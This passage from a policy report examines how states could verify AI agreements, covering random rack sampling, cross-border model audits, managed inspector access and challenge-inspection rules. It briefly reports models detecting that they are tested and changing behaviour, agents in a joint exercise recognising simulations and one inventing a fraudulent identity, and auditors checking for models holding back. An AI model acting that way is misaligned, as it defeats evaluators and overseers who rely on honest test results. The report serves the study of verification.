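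Researchers also disagree about which sites matter. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of chips for months, which exempts most ordinary companies. Harack and colleagues include small data centres because they assume training could be split across sites. In the MIRI survey, the concern is groups of around 5,000 chips working together. The choice greatly affects the inspectors' workload. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

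The MIRI survey predicts that whistleblowers and interviews will be effective, whereas Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The more cautious view is better supported, since no AI agreement has yet tested either method. Where the three studies agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they share contributors. Miles Brundage is an author of both the Baker and Harack reports, and Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI survey, contributed to the Harack report.

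### How many racks to check

Inspectors cannot examine every rack of chips in a large data centre, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If the host has altered a share *p* of its racks and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered rack is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the host has altered 5 per cent of the racks, 59 checks give a 95 per cent chance:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95.

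At 1 per cent it takes 299 checks:

1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95.

The size of the data centre hardly affects the chance of detection, as long as it is much larger than the sample. The same formula applies to records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that inspectors who check 3,200 records at random have a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records.

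The share of diverted chips that inspectors need to detect depends on the agreement. To complete a secret run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, a site with 100,000 chips would have to divert about 8 per cent of them, and inspectors would probably discover this by checking 36 racks. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take less than 0.1 per cent of the chips, which might fit in one rack. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one altered rack among 1,000, inspectors would have to open 950. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered rack. If they recognise one only half the time, and 5 per cent of racks are altered, they would need 119 checks instead of 59 for the same chance of finding one.

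Before inspectors can select racks at random, the host has to give them a complete, numbered list, because they can never select a rack that is missing from it. To keep either side from influencing the draw, each can choose a secret number and send the other a cryptographic hash of it. Both sides then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the racks. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's.

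The host must then leave the equipment alone until the inspectors arrive, and open whichever racks they have selected for the sample. If it exempts 5 per cent of the racks as military, inspectors cannot learn anything about those racks from the sample. Sampling records creates a storage burden, because the host cannot know which ones inspectors will choose and must keep all of them for as long as the agreement allows inspectors to ask.

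### How much doubt to accept

A government can't calculate whether a 95 per cent chance of detection is enough. War on the Rocks, an American publication on military affairs, illustrates this with the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. In early 1963 the United States was asking for seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three. Both numbers came from political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept, not from seismology. Each government also knew that inspections created opportunities for espionage.

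Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 14 per cent chance with seven. They would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven inspections would make them close to certain of finding the test. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the negotiations for a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

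Monitoring AI would involve similar judgments. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to respond only when many chips showed the same pattern. Requiring a clearer pattern would protect an honest host from false accusations, but it would also make cheating easier for a dishonest one. War on the Rocks adds that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more assurance. Governments should therefore agree on the alarm rule and the number of visits before anyone installs a sensor, because after the first alarm each side will know which rule suits it.

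## Auditing AI models for a foreign government

Power meters and chip counts can show that a company completed a large training run, but not whether the resulting model would help someone make a pathogen. To find that out, somebody has to examine the model and the company that built it. A foreign government will seldom do this itself. More often it will receive a report from another country's auditors and have to decide how much of it to believe.

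### The steps of an audit

In the earlier example of the company with 50,000 chips, the government promised a foreign partner that no model of that size would go on sale before it was tested for help with biological weapons. The audit begins with the standard, meaning the questions, the scoring rules and the passing score. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should be able to set their own measures, because otherwise they may only confirm the ones the company chose. The two governments would have to agree on the main test in advance, but they could still let the auditors add others.

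At a minimum, the auditors then need to be able to send the model a large number of questions. They should also get a version with its safeguards switched off, to see what a thief who stole the weights could get from the model, because the ordinary version shows only what a member of the public could get.

The auditors test the model with questions the company has never seen, and specialists try to use prompts to get around its safeguards. The auditors also repeat some of the company's tests to check whether the results match. A fingerprint of the weights lets them confirm later that the released model is the one they tested.

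Next the auditors review the company's safety procedures. They read release checklists and records of decisions, and they interview staff in several departments, because practice can differ from written policy. For example, a company might have a rule that a failed test delays the release, but also have meeting minutes that record a manager waiving it.

The final report should state what the auditors examined, what access they had, what they concluded and how confident they are. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The full report might go to a regulator and a shorter version to everyone else. The report should also specify the conditions under which it expires, since an update to the model can make a correct finding misleading within days.

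### What each level of access can establish

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The costs and dates below are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Main access | What auditors could conclude | What they could miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions to the model and a few documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
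| 2 | Internal records, test logs, staff and part of the model's workings | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Undeclared models and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; possible by mid-2026 with investment |
| 3 | Weights, training data and all relevant records, over several years | The company had no large undeclared training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment, or collusion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
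| 4 | All of this, plus checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | The company kept to the agreement even if it had tried to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

Auditors who have the weights can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities and search its internal calculations for signs that it is holding back. Auditors at the third level also need records of how the company used its computing power so that they can rule out a large secret training run.

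Auditors at the second level assume the company is not actively deceiving them. An insurer can probably accept that assumption, but a rival government may suspect the company and its home state are cheating together. Brundage and colleagues therefore think US-China cooperation may need the fourth level, which they considered infeasible when they wrote.

That may be too demanding for a narrow promise. At the higher levels, auditors assess the whole company, but the biology promise concerns one released model. Foreign inspectors who watched the test and took the fingerprint themselves would have to trust the company about little else.

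### The national schemes that exist now

A government that wants assurance today has to start from schemes that other governments designed for domestic use.

| Scheme | Binding on developers? | Who examines the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The European Commission, or experts it appoints |
| British and American government testing | No | A government institute |
| White House Accord | No | An outside auditor that the company hires |
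| California's and Illinois's laws | Yes | Mainly the company, whose claims state bodies can check |
| China's registration and testing rules | Yes | The company and its regulators |

The Commission has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. It can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover American and Chinese models on the EU market. However, the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

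British and American testers depend on the companies' consent. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, but hoped good practice would later inform formal standards. It also warned that risks now emerge during development, before many outside tests begin.

The White House Accord adds a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that outside evaluators have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess. Two companies could hire auditors to do very different work and both say they had kept the pledge.

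California's disclosure law binds companies but lets them design their own safety practices. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California still has to settle basic matters such as how detailed a company's safety framework must be. A foreign government could read the published documents, but a company can comply easily by setting itself lenient rules.

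China requires developers to register and test their models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) traces these rules to the government's wish to control information online. Regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and to regulate companion chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents. For now, a foreign government that relied on a Chinese registration would learn mainly that a service had met China's content rules.

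### What happened when government institutes tested together

The international network of government AI institutes has the most experience with cross-border testing. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, India and Russia are not members. The United States was not among the nine participants in the network's second and third joint exercises.

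The second exercise compared safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. One model gave acceptable answers 85 per cent of the time on average and the other 74 per cent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

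The institutes also had another AI model grade the answers, and compared its grades with those of human graders. The two disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. The most common disagreement arose when the tested model began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the AI grader marked the answer acceptable because of the warning.

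Some disagreements came from differences in national law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, where the copyright expired in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful.

The third exercise tested two AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. The agents passed about 46 per cent and 23 per cent of the tasks. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools badly, so a foreign minister who saw only the pass rate might overestimate how dangerous the agent was.

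Human graders sometimes disagreed about the same record of an agent's actions, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some graders forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to judge. The two AI graders disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

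Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran a separate set of hacking tests. On a benchmark of 79 tasks, two agents attempted each task ten times. On 45 tasks, one agent succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and the other agent did so on 39. Two honest testers who each ran the benchmark once could therefore report different results. Extra attempts made the results more stable up to about the fifth and added little after that. Raising a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output made one agent worse and barely affected the other.

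These exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, and the models were well short of today's frontier. They are still useful evidence for treaty negotiators, because even friendly institutes with a common plan had to work out how to translate and grade each test and how often to repeat it. Between rivals, innocent differences in these choices could look like cheating. The network has begun to write down what it has learned. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance document after a meeting in Seoul in July.

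### Singapore and AI Verify

Singapore led the second exercise and the fraud and leakage part of the third. It ran those tests on Moonshot, an open-source toolkit, and gave the other institutes grading guides. Its older toolkit, AI Verify, which companies use voluntarily, combines software tests with checks on a company's procedures.

Singapore now wants to turn this experience into an international standard. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) describes the country's proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise ways of testing generative AI so that results from different countries are easier to compare. More than 35 national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, attended the April meeting that considered it. That makes the international standards body a better place than the institutes' network to agree on methods with China, although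 approval usually takes years.

Open tools let a foreign auditor rerun a test exactly. But models can learn the answers to widely published questions, as Max Fenkell of Scale, an American AI company, pointed out in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best compromise is probably to publish the software and grading rules but keep the questions secret.

### When one state can accept another's audit

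Mutual recognition means that two states accept each other's audits instead of repeating them. Medicines inspection shows how long this can take. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to work towards relying on each other's inspections of drug factories. Their regulators then had to assess each other's inspectorates, and the American regulator did not finish recognising those of all 28 EU members until July 2019. Each side kept the right to carry out its own inspections.

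The American regulator judged the inspectorates, so it did not have to judge every factory. An AI agreement would need a similar assessment of auditors. Before accepting a report, a state would want to know who appoints the auditors, who pays them and who can dismiss them. It would also need to know what access they had and which version of the test they used. It should ask whether they have ever failed a model from their own country, and what happened next.

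Auditors' competence is easier to check than their independence. Each state could give the other's auditors a model with a planted weakness and see whether they find it. Auditors who missed several planted weaknesses would not deserve recognition, even if they were honest.

Auditing AI models differs from inspecting medicines in two ways. A factory may make the same tablet for years, whereas an AI company can change its model next week, so recognition would have to cover repeated checks. Drug inspectors also have legal powers, but if a state recognised audits under a voluntary scheme, a company could end the arrangement by refusing the next audit.

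### A shared weapons test and separate political tests

Suppose a company wants to sell the same model in two states, only one of which censors political content. Their governments agree on a common test of whether the model will help with chemical weapons, and each sets its own rules for political content.

The test questions should describe acts, such as making a nerve agent. A question about helping "extremists" would make the result depend on politics, because the governments disagree about who the extremists are. Auditors should also run the test in both languages, since a safeguard that works in English may be weaker in another language.

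Audits could build on existing tests such as DualChem, which Scale developed with the American government's testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. When Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Sheehan thinks the two governments could share approaches to such tests if they favour techniques that improve safety much more than capability.

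Two states could each write 300 secret questions and send them to a computing site they both trust. NIST, the American standards agency, runs a smaller version of this. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, outsiders supply test data, developers supply models, and NIST reports the scores while keeping the data out of training. If one state's questions drew far more harmful answers than the other's, experts from both states could read a sample to check that the questions were fair.

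Suppose that the agreed limit is harmful help on 2 per cent of such questions, or 12 out of 600. Chance alone can move the score a long way. If the answers are independent, a model exactly at the limit will usually score within

12 ± 1.96 × √(600 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 12 ± 7,

so anything from 5 to 19 harmful answers would be unsurprising. A model that gave nine might still be over the limit. To be more certain, the governments could set the pass mark at five, which a model at the limit would reach only about 2 per cent of the time. They would then also fail some models that were safely under it.

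The weapons test should come last for each version, after every other change to the model. If the company retrains its model to meet the censoring state's political rules, the weights change and the fingerprint no longer matches. Retraining might also weaken the safeguards against weapons.

The auditors would then exchange the fingerprint, the test version, the date and the weapons score. The censoring state would keep its political results at home, and the other state's auditors would neither see nor sign them.

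### Doubts about the models, the auditors and the institutes

Some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. In the third joint exercise, the two agents showed signs of recognising a simulation in at least seven English cases. One agent invented an identity for a fraudulent application and then advised using such simulations responsibly. Auditors can use more realistic tasks, look inside the model for signs that it is holding back, and compare its test answers with records of real use. This requires at least the second level of access. Even then, as Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR, it is very difficult to know what results mean outside the tested settings. An audit report should therefore claim only that the model passed a particular test under stated conditions.

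Auditors paid by developers have a reason to please them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks that frontier companies not own evaluators or do other significant business with them. Scale would struggle to meet these conditions as an auditor, since Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025. The letter comes from people who would gain work from more audits, but its conditions are sensible. They still allow the developer to choose an auditor and pay its fee. At their third level, Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the developer to pay. Governments could afford that, because 20 second-level audits a year would cost roughly $20 million. A joint body could also collect the money from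 developers and assign the auditors.

National institutes don't depend on developers' fees, but they answer to governments that may want their own companies to win. One remedy is to let the other state's auditors repeat a sample of the work, including work on models that passed. Another is to use institutes from countries without frontier developers. The Lowy Institute commentary proposes Australia, but concedes that Beijing would be unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Australia's institute also has only 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years, no explicit role in verification and no AI-specific law to support it. Repeating a sample is the better remedy for now because it doesn't require a neutral country.

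## Giving inspectors access without exposing secrets

A foreign auditor who repeats part of a company's work will see things unrelated to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this side effect is the main reason rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons. They call the problem a trade-off between transparency and security.

### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

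The argument starts with two rivals who would both save money by ending an arms race. Each is tempted to cheat, so an agreement lasts only if monitoring is likely enough to catch cheating. Satellites and spies can sometimes do this without the monitored state's permission. If they can't, that state has to let the other side's inspectors in, and they learn about its weaknesses as well as its compliance. If they learn enough, their government would gain more by exploiting those weaknesses than by keeping the agreement. The host foresees this and refuses. An agreement is therefore possible only if the host can safely give enough access to deter cheating.

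In a simplified version of their model, a state will not cheat as long as

[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)] × *L* ≥ *s* × *G* − *c*.

Here *s* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, and *d* is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *L* is what the state loses when the agreement ends, *G* is what it gains from the new weapon, and *c* is what it spends on the attempt. If *s* is 0.2, *L* is 10, *G* is 40 and *c* is 1, the condition becomes 2 + 8*d* ≥ 7, so monitors need at least a 62.5 per cent chance of catching the attempt. If the host can safely allow enough access for an 80 per cent chance, the two states have room to bargain. If the host can safely allow only enough for a 50 per cent chance, no inspection plan will work, although both states would be better off with an agreement.

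The treaties between the world wars fit this account. Spies could easily count battleships under construction, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft did need them, but Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have seen how small its stocks of war material had become. An AI laboratory might similarly want to hide idle chips or a failed training run.

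The model also assumes that enough access would make detection certain, which is doubtful for AI because data centres may be hidden. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) puts more weight on domestic and international politics as the main obstacle to nuclear verification. Coe and Vaynman reply to this kind of objection that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy because the access they demand is dangerous to grant.

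### One data centre with three kinds of customer

A hypothetical site has 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 serve paying customers, 25,000 serve researchers and 15,000 serve the armed forces. The government has promised that nobody there will carry out an undeclared training run above 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 2.9 million chip-days. Inspectors read the main power meter and check the commercial and research logs. They can then estimate by subtraction how heavily the military chips are used, without seeing any military records.

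In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) lists what else inspectors might learn from such a site: how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. A rival might also infer from a sudden rise in military use that the armed forces were preparing for something.

The host could ask inspectors to stay out of the military section. They would then need to confirm only how many chips it holds and that no fast connection links them to the rest of the site. On their own, 15,000 chips would take about 193 days to complete a forbidden run:

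2.9 million ÷ 15,000 ≈ 193 days.

An exemption for 5,000 chips would stretch this to about 19 months, by which time the model might be out of date. But ten sites with the same exemption could together finish in 58 days, so any limit on exempt chips would have to cover the whole country.

The host could also move its military customers to another building. Inspectors would then find fewer secrets at the first site, but the second would be the obvious place to cheat.

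### Between missile silos and biotechnology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. They also ask how widely armed forces and civilian industries use the technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to come across unrelated secrets. Their study covers 24 weapons technologies, including these:

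| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements faced few information problems | Warships and aircraft: states watched from outside or restricted visits |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Modern biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements, and none with good verification |

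Few civilian structures look like missile silos, and an inspector at a silo learns little about the rest of the economy. A fermenter, by contrast, may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's study does not classify AI chips because it leaves out components such as microprocessors. Daley places large clusters of chips between silos and fermenters. These clusters are physical installations that use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve a shop, a laboratory and an intelligence agency.

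Where AI chips fall in the table also depends on the claim being verified. Inspectors can distinguish a huge training run from ordinary computing fairly well, so a limit on the size of training runs belongs near warships. They would struggle to verify a promise that a run had no military purpose. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI itself to fall in the worst group, since any sign of military use would be hidden in the code. They suggest that states regulate how others use such technologies instead of which ones they possess, although states would then discover violations only after the damage was done.

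Technologies can also move between groups. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched civilian and military rockets from similar pads, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the 1970s its military missiles were in silos and looked different from its civilian rockets. States could similarly make AI easier to monitor by requiring all large runs to take place at dedicated sites. If developers learn to split runs among many small sites, AI will become harder to monitor, as biotechnology is.

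### Votkinsk and Utah

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off between access and secrecy. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) reports that the two missiles had the same first stage. Both were mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably.

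In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one production facility. It also devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

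The resident inspectors at Votkinsk mostly worked at the gates and along the perimeter and stayed out of the workshops. They examined vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and later X-rayed missiles inside their canisters. Their Soviet counterparts monitored a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. At former SS-20 bases, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish the SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the SS-25, which carried one.

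American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under these rules, but they thought the remaining access was enough. The Soviet side also changed its mind because its political leaders decided that the generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This change had little to do with technology and supports Panda's emphasis on politics, because the leaders' view of the danger changed more than the danger itself did.

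Monitoring the gates would work for AI chips, which arrive on trucks in large numbers, but not for trained models, because an employee could carry a frontier model's weights out on a pocket-sized drive. The inspectors at Votkinsk did not face this problem and could ignore small vehicles, because no banned missile would fit in one.

### How intelligence use damaged the inspections in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had given up its banned weapons programmes. A UN commission called UNSCOM inspected the chemical, biological and longer-range missile programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear programme. Inspectors had good reason to ask for more access, because Iraq had hidden much of its biological programme and they learned its extent only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

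Saddam also had a reason to refuse inspectors access. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, recount that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The inspectors needed to enter palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, but where Saddam also lived, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also ran his bodyguard. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places, and in captured recordings Iraqi officials worry that the inspections would endanger the regime.

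American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. In fact Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them when sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections, and therefore peace, would have been possible without the trade-off. That goes too far, since parts of the American government wanted Saddam gone anyway. But their account shows why inspectors should not treat a refusal as proof of guilt.

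In February 1998 the UN and Iraq agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. The visits took place, but Iraqi cooperation broke down later that year. The UN then replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff lent by governments. This reduced the conflict of loyalties but could not stop an intelligence service from recruiting an inspector.

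American and Soviet inspection teams also included intelligence officers (Vaynman 2021, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*), and both governments quietly accepted this. Each could spy on the other, and neither was using inspections to organise a coup. Mutual access might make some spying tolerable between the United States and China too, but a small state that hosts data centres would not have the protection of mutual access.

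### Ways to limit what inspectors learn

*Managed access* is inspection under agreed limits that let the host shield what is irrelevant to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out detailed rules for it in challenge inspections. Chemical companies had pressed for an inspection system that would protect their trade secrets. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way.

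Governments have practised the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules in exercises, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how the rules would work with a hostile host. A data centre could easily cover its screens and let inspectors choose racks at random. However, the convention lets the host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country before admitting them to the site. A chemical may leave traces for longer than that, but an operator can stop a training run and delete the files in minutes. Managed access to AI would therefore need records that the host could not alter before the inspectors arrived.

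States can also restrict the inspectors' routes and equipment. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited where inspectors could go and for how long. Vaynman uses the term "demonstrable control" for the host's ability to confirm exactly what a device can collect. For example, the states might agree on a meter with a fixed resolution and a switch that limits when it records. The inspectors could bring several identical meters, and the host would choose one to install and another to take apart. But the inspecting state may not want to reveal how its best sensors work, and nobody has shown that demonstrable control would work for a frontier data centre against a hostile state.

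Some instruments show only a yes or a no. Researchers have built prototypes that measure a nuclear warhead, keep the readings behind an electronic barrier and display only whether the warhead matches an agreed type. No treaty has used one. For AI, such a device might show whether a site's power use stayed below a limit. Help Net Security notes that a model gives no comparable outward sign of whether it would disobey an order, so an instrument cannot determine that.

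Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors ask enough questions. Ten answers can distinguish up to 1,024 (2^10) possibilities, so an inspector who could change the power limit with each question could use them to narrow a 100-megawatt range to about a tenth of a megawatt. The agreement should fix both the questions and how often inspectors may ask them.

Cryptographers have a stricter method, the *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a host wants to convince a colour-blind inspector that two balls are different colours. The inspector hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the host whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the host can always tell, but if they are the same, the host can only guess. A host who was guessing would have less than a one-in-a-million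 chance of being right twenty times in a row, so twenty correct answers convince the inspector, though she still does not know either colour.

Similar proofs can in principle confirm that a computation produced a stated result without exposing the data. Like re-run samples, however, they cannot rule out other work on the same chips. Many of the confidential checks that Baker and colleagues describe for AI chips are still unbuilt or have not faced serious attempts to break them. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but notes that this does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

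Finally, an agreement can restrict what inspectors keep. They might take away only fingerprints of the records and leave the originals in a sealed store at the site. A promise to delete data is weaker, because nobody can prove that no copy exists. If records are stored for less time, inspectors also could not use better methods later to find an old violation.

### Whether better analysis makes agreement easier

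Improved sensors and software might let states learn more about compliance with fewer visits. Daley accepts this but argues that better analysis also reveals more about matters unrelated to compliance. A series of reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Analysts could combine those reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when the next model was due. Hosts also have to consider what a future AI system might find in the data they hand over today.

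Daley thinks this can become a cycle. A host that fears such inferences provides less data, and the other state becomes less certain that the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the host more afraid. A better monitoring system could therefore make agreement harder.

The history of missile talks gives some support to the more hopeful view. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made the American-Soviet arms limits of the 1970s possible by letting each side monitor the other without admitting inspectors. But Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of the change to missiles becoming easier to tell from civilian rockets. If they are right, better sensors alone would not have been enough.

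Vaynman's 2021 article suggests a way to reconcile the two views. Better observation from outside a country makes agreement easier because the host does not have to admit anyone, while better instruments inside a site help only if the host can control what they collect. Satellites cannot show what chips are computing, so much of AI monitoring depends on instruments inside sites. Daley's warning is therefore more relevant to AI than the success of satellites, though he does not measure whether unwanted inference would grow faster than detection.

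A power meter that records every second would produce 7.8 million readings in 90 days, while one that reports a daily total would produce 90. Daily totals are enough to show that a site used far more electricity than its declared work required. But software that recognises hidden training within seconds needs detailed recordings of the current, which would also reveal the most about permitted work.

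States could measure this before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing concepts for the nuclear test-ban monitoring system, and Daley proposes much shorter rounds of joint testing for AI. Engineers could set up an invented military project and an invented forbidden run in a test data centre. Analysts would receive only the data the agreement would allow and try to find both. If they often found the military project but missed the forbidden run, the governments would know to change the instruments before using them at a real site.

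## What happens when a state is suspected of a breach

Suspicion usually starts when two figures that should match don't, as with the 3 million chip-days missing from the accounts of the site with 100,000 chips. The IAEA looks for such mismatches in nuclear programmes by comparing three kinds of information, which Krawec lists as what a state reports, what inspectors collect themselves, and everything else, from news articles to tips from other governments. Most mismatches have ordinary explanations. When one doesn't, somebody has to question the state, decide whether to send inspectors, judge what they find and choose a response.

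### Asking for an explanation

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives a state 10 days to answer a question about its compliance. The state asking can also put its question through the Executive Council, the 41-member committee that supervises the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have experts examine the evidence. If the doubt lasts more than 60 days, the state that raised it can request a special session of all member states.

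The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which is not yet in force, gives a suspected state 48 hours to reply. A short deadline made sense because the radioactive gases that escape from an underground test decay within weeks. A data centre's logs can disappear much faster, so 48 hours suits AI better than a longer deadline. It would be fair to an honest host, which could send records it already had.

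### Deciding whether to send inspectors

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test-ban treaty | Iran nuclear deal of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand access | Any member state | Any member state | The IAEA |
| Who decides a dispute | Executive Council of 41 | Executive Council of 51 | Joint Commission of 8 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve it | 5 to settle how Iran must resolve the concern |
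| Time for the decision | 12 hours | 96 hours | 7 days, after 14 days of talks |
| When inspectors get in | On site about five days after the host receives notice | In the country within six days of the request | Within 24 days of the request |

A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it, so it proceeds if 11 members decline to oppose it. The Council may stop it only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection fails if 22 members decline to support it, so abstaining, the easiest choice for a nervous government, has the same effect as voting for the accused.

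The test-ban treaty also requires the accuser to base its request on data from the international monitoring network, its own satellites and sensors, or both. A state that makes an abusive request may have to pay for the preparations, and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections or sit on the Council.

The Iran deal's 24 days start with the formal request for access and consist of 14 for talks between Iran and the IAEA, 7 for the Joint Commission and 3 for Iran to comply. The text annexed to *UNSC Res 2231*, the UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal in July 2015, sets no deadline for the questions that come before the request. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, counted between 24 and 54 days for the whole dispute.

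### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in almost thirty years, even though the rule favours accusers. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from the arms control specialist Paul Walker, who asked why Washington had not sent inspectors if it knew enough about the sites to attack them.

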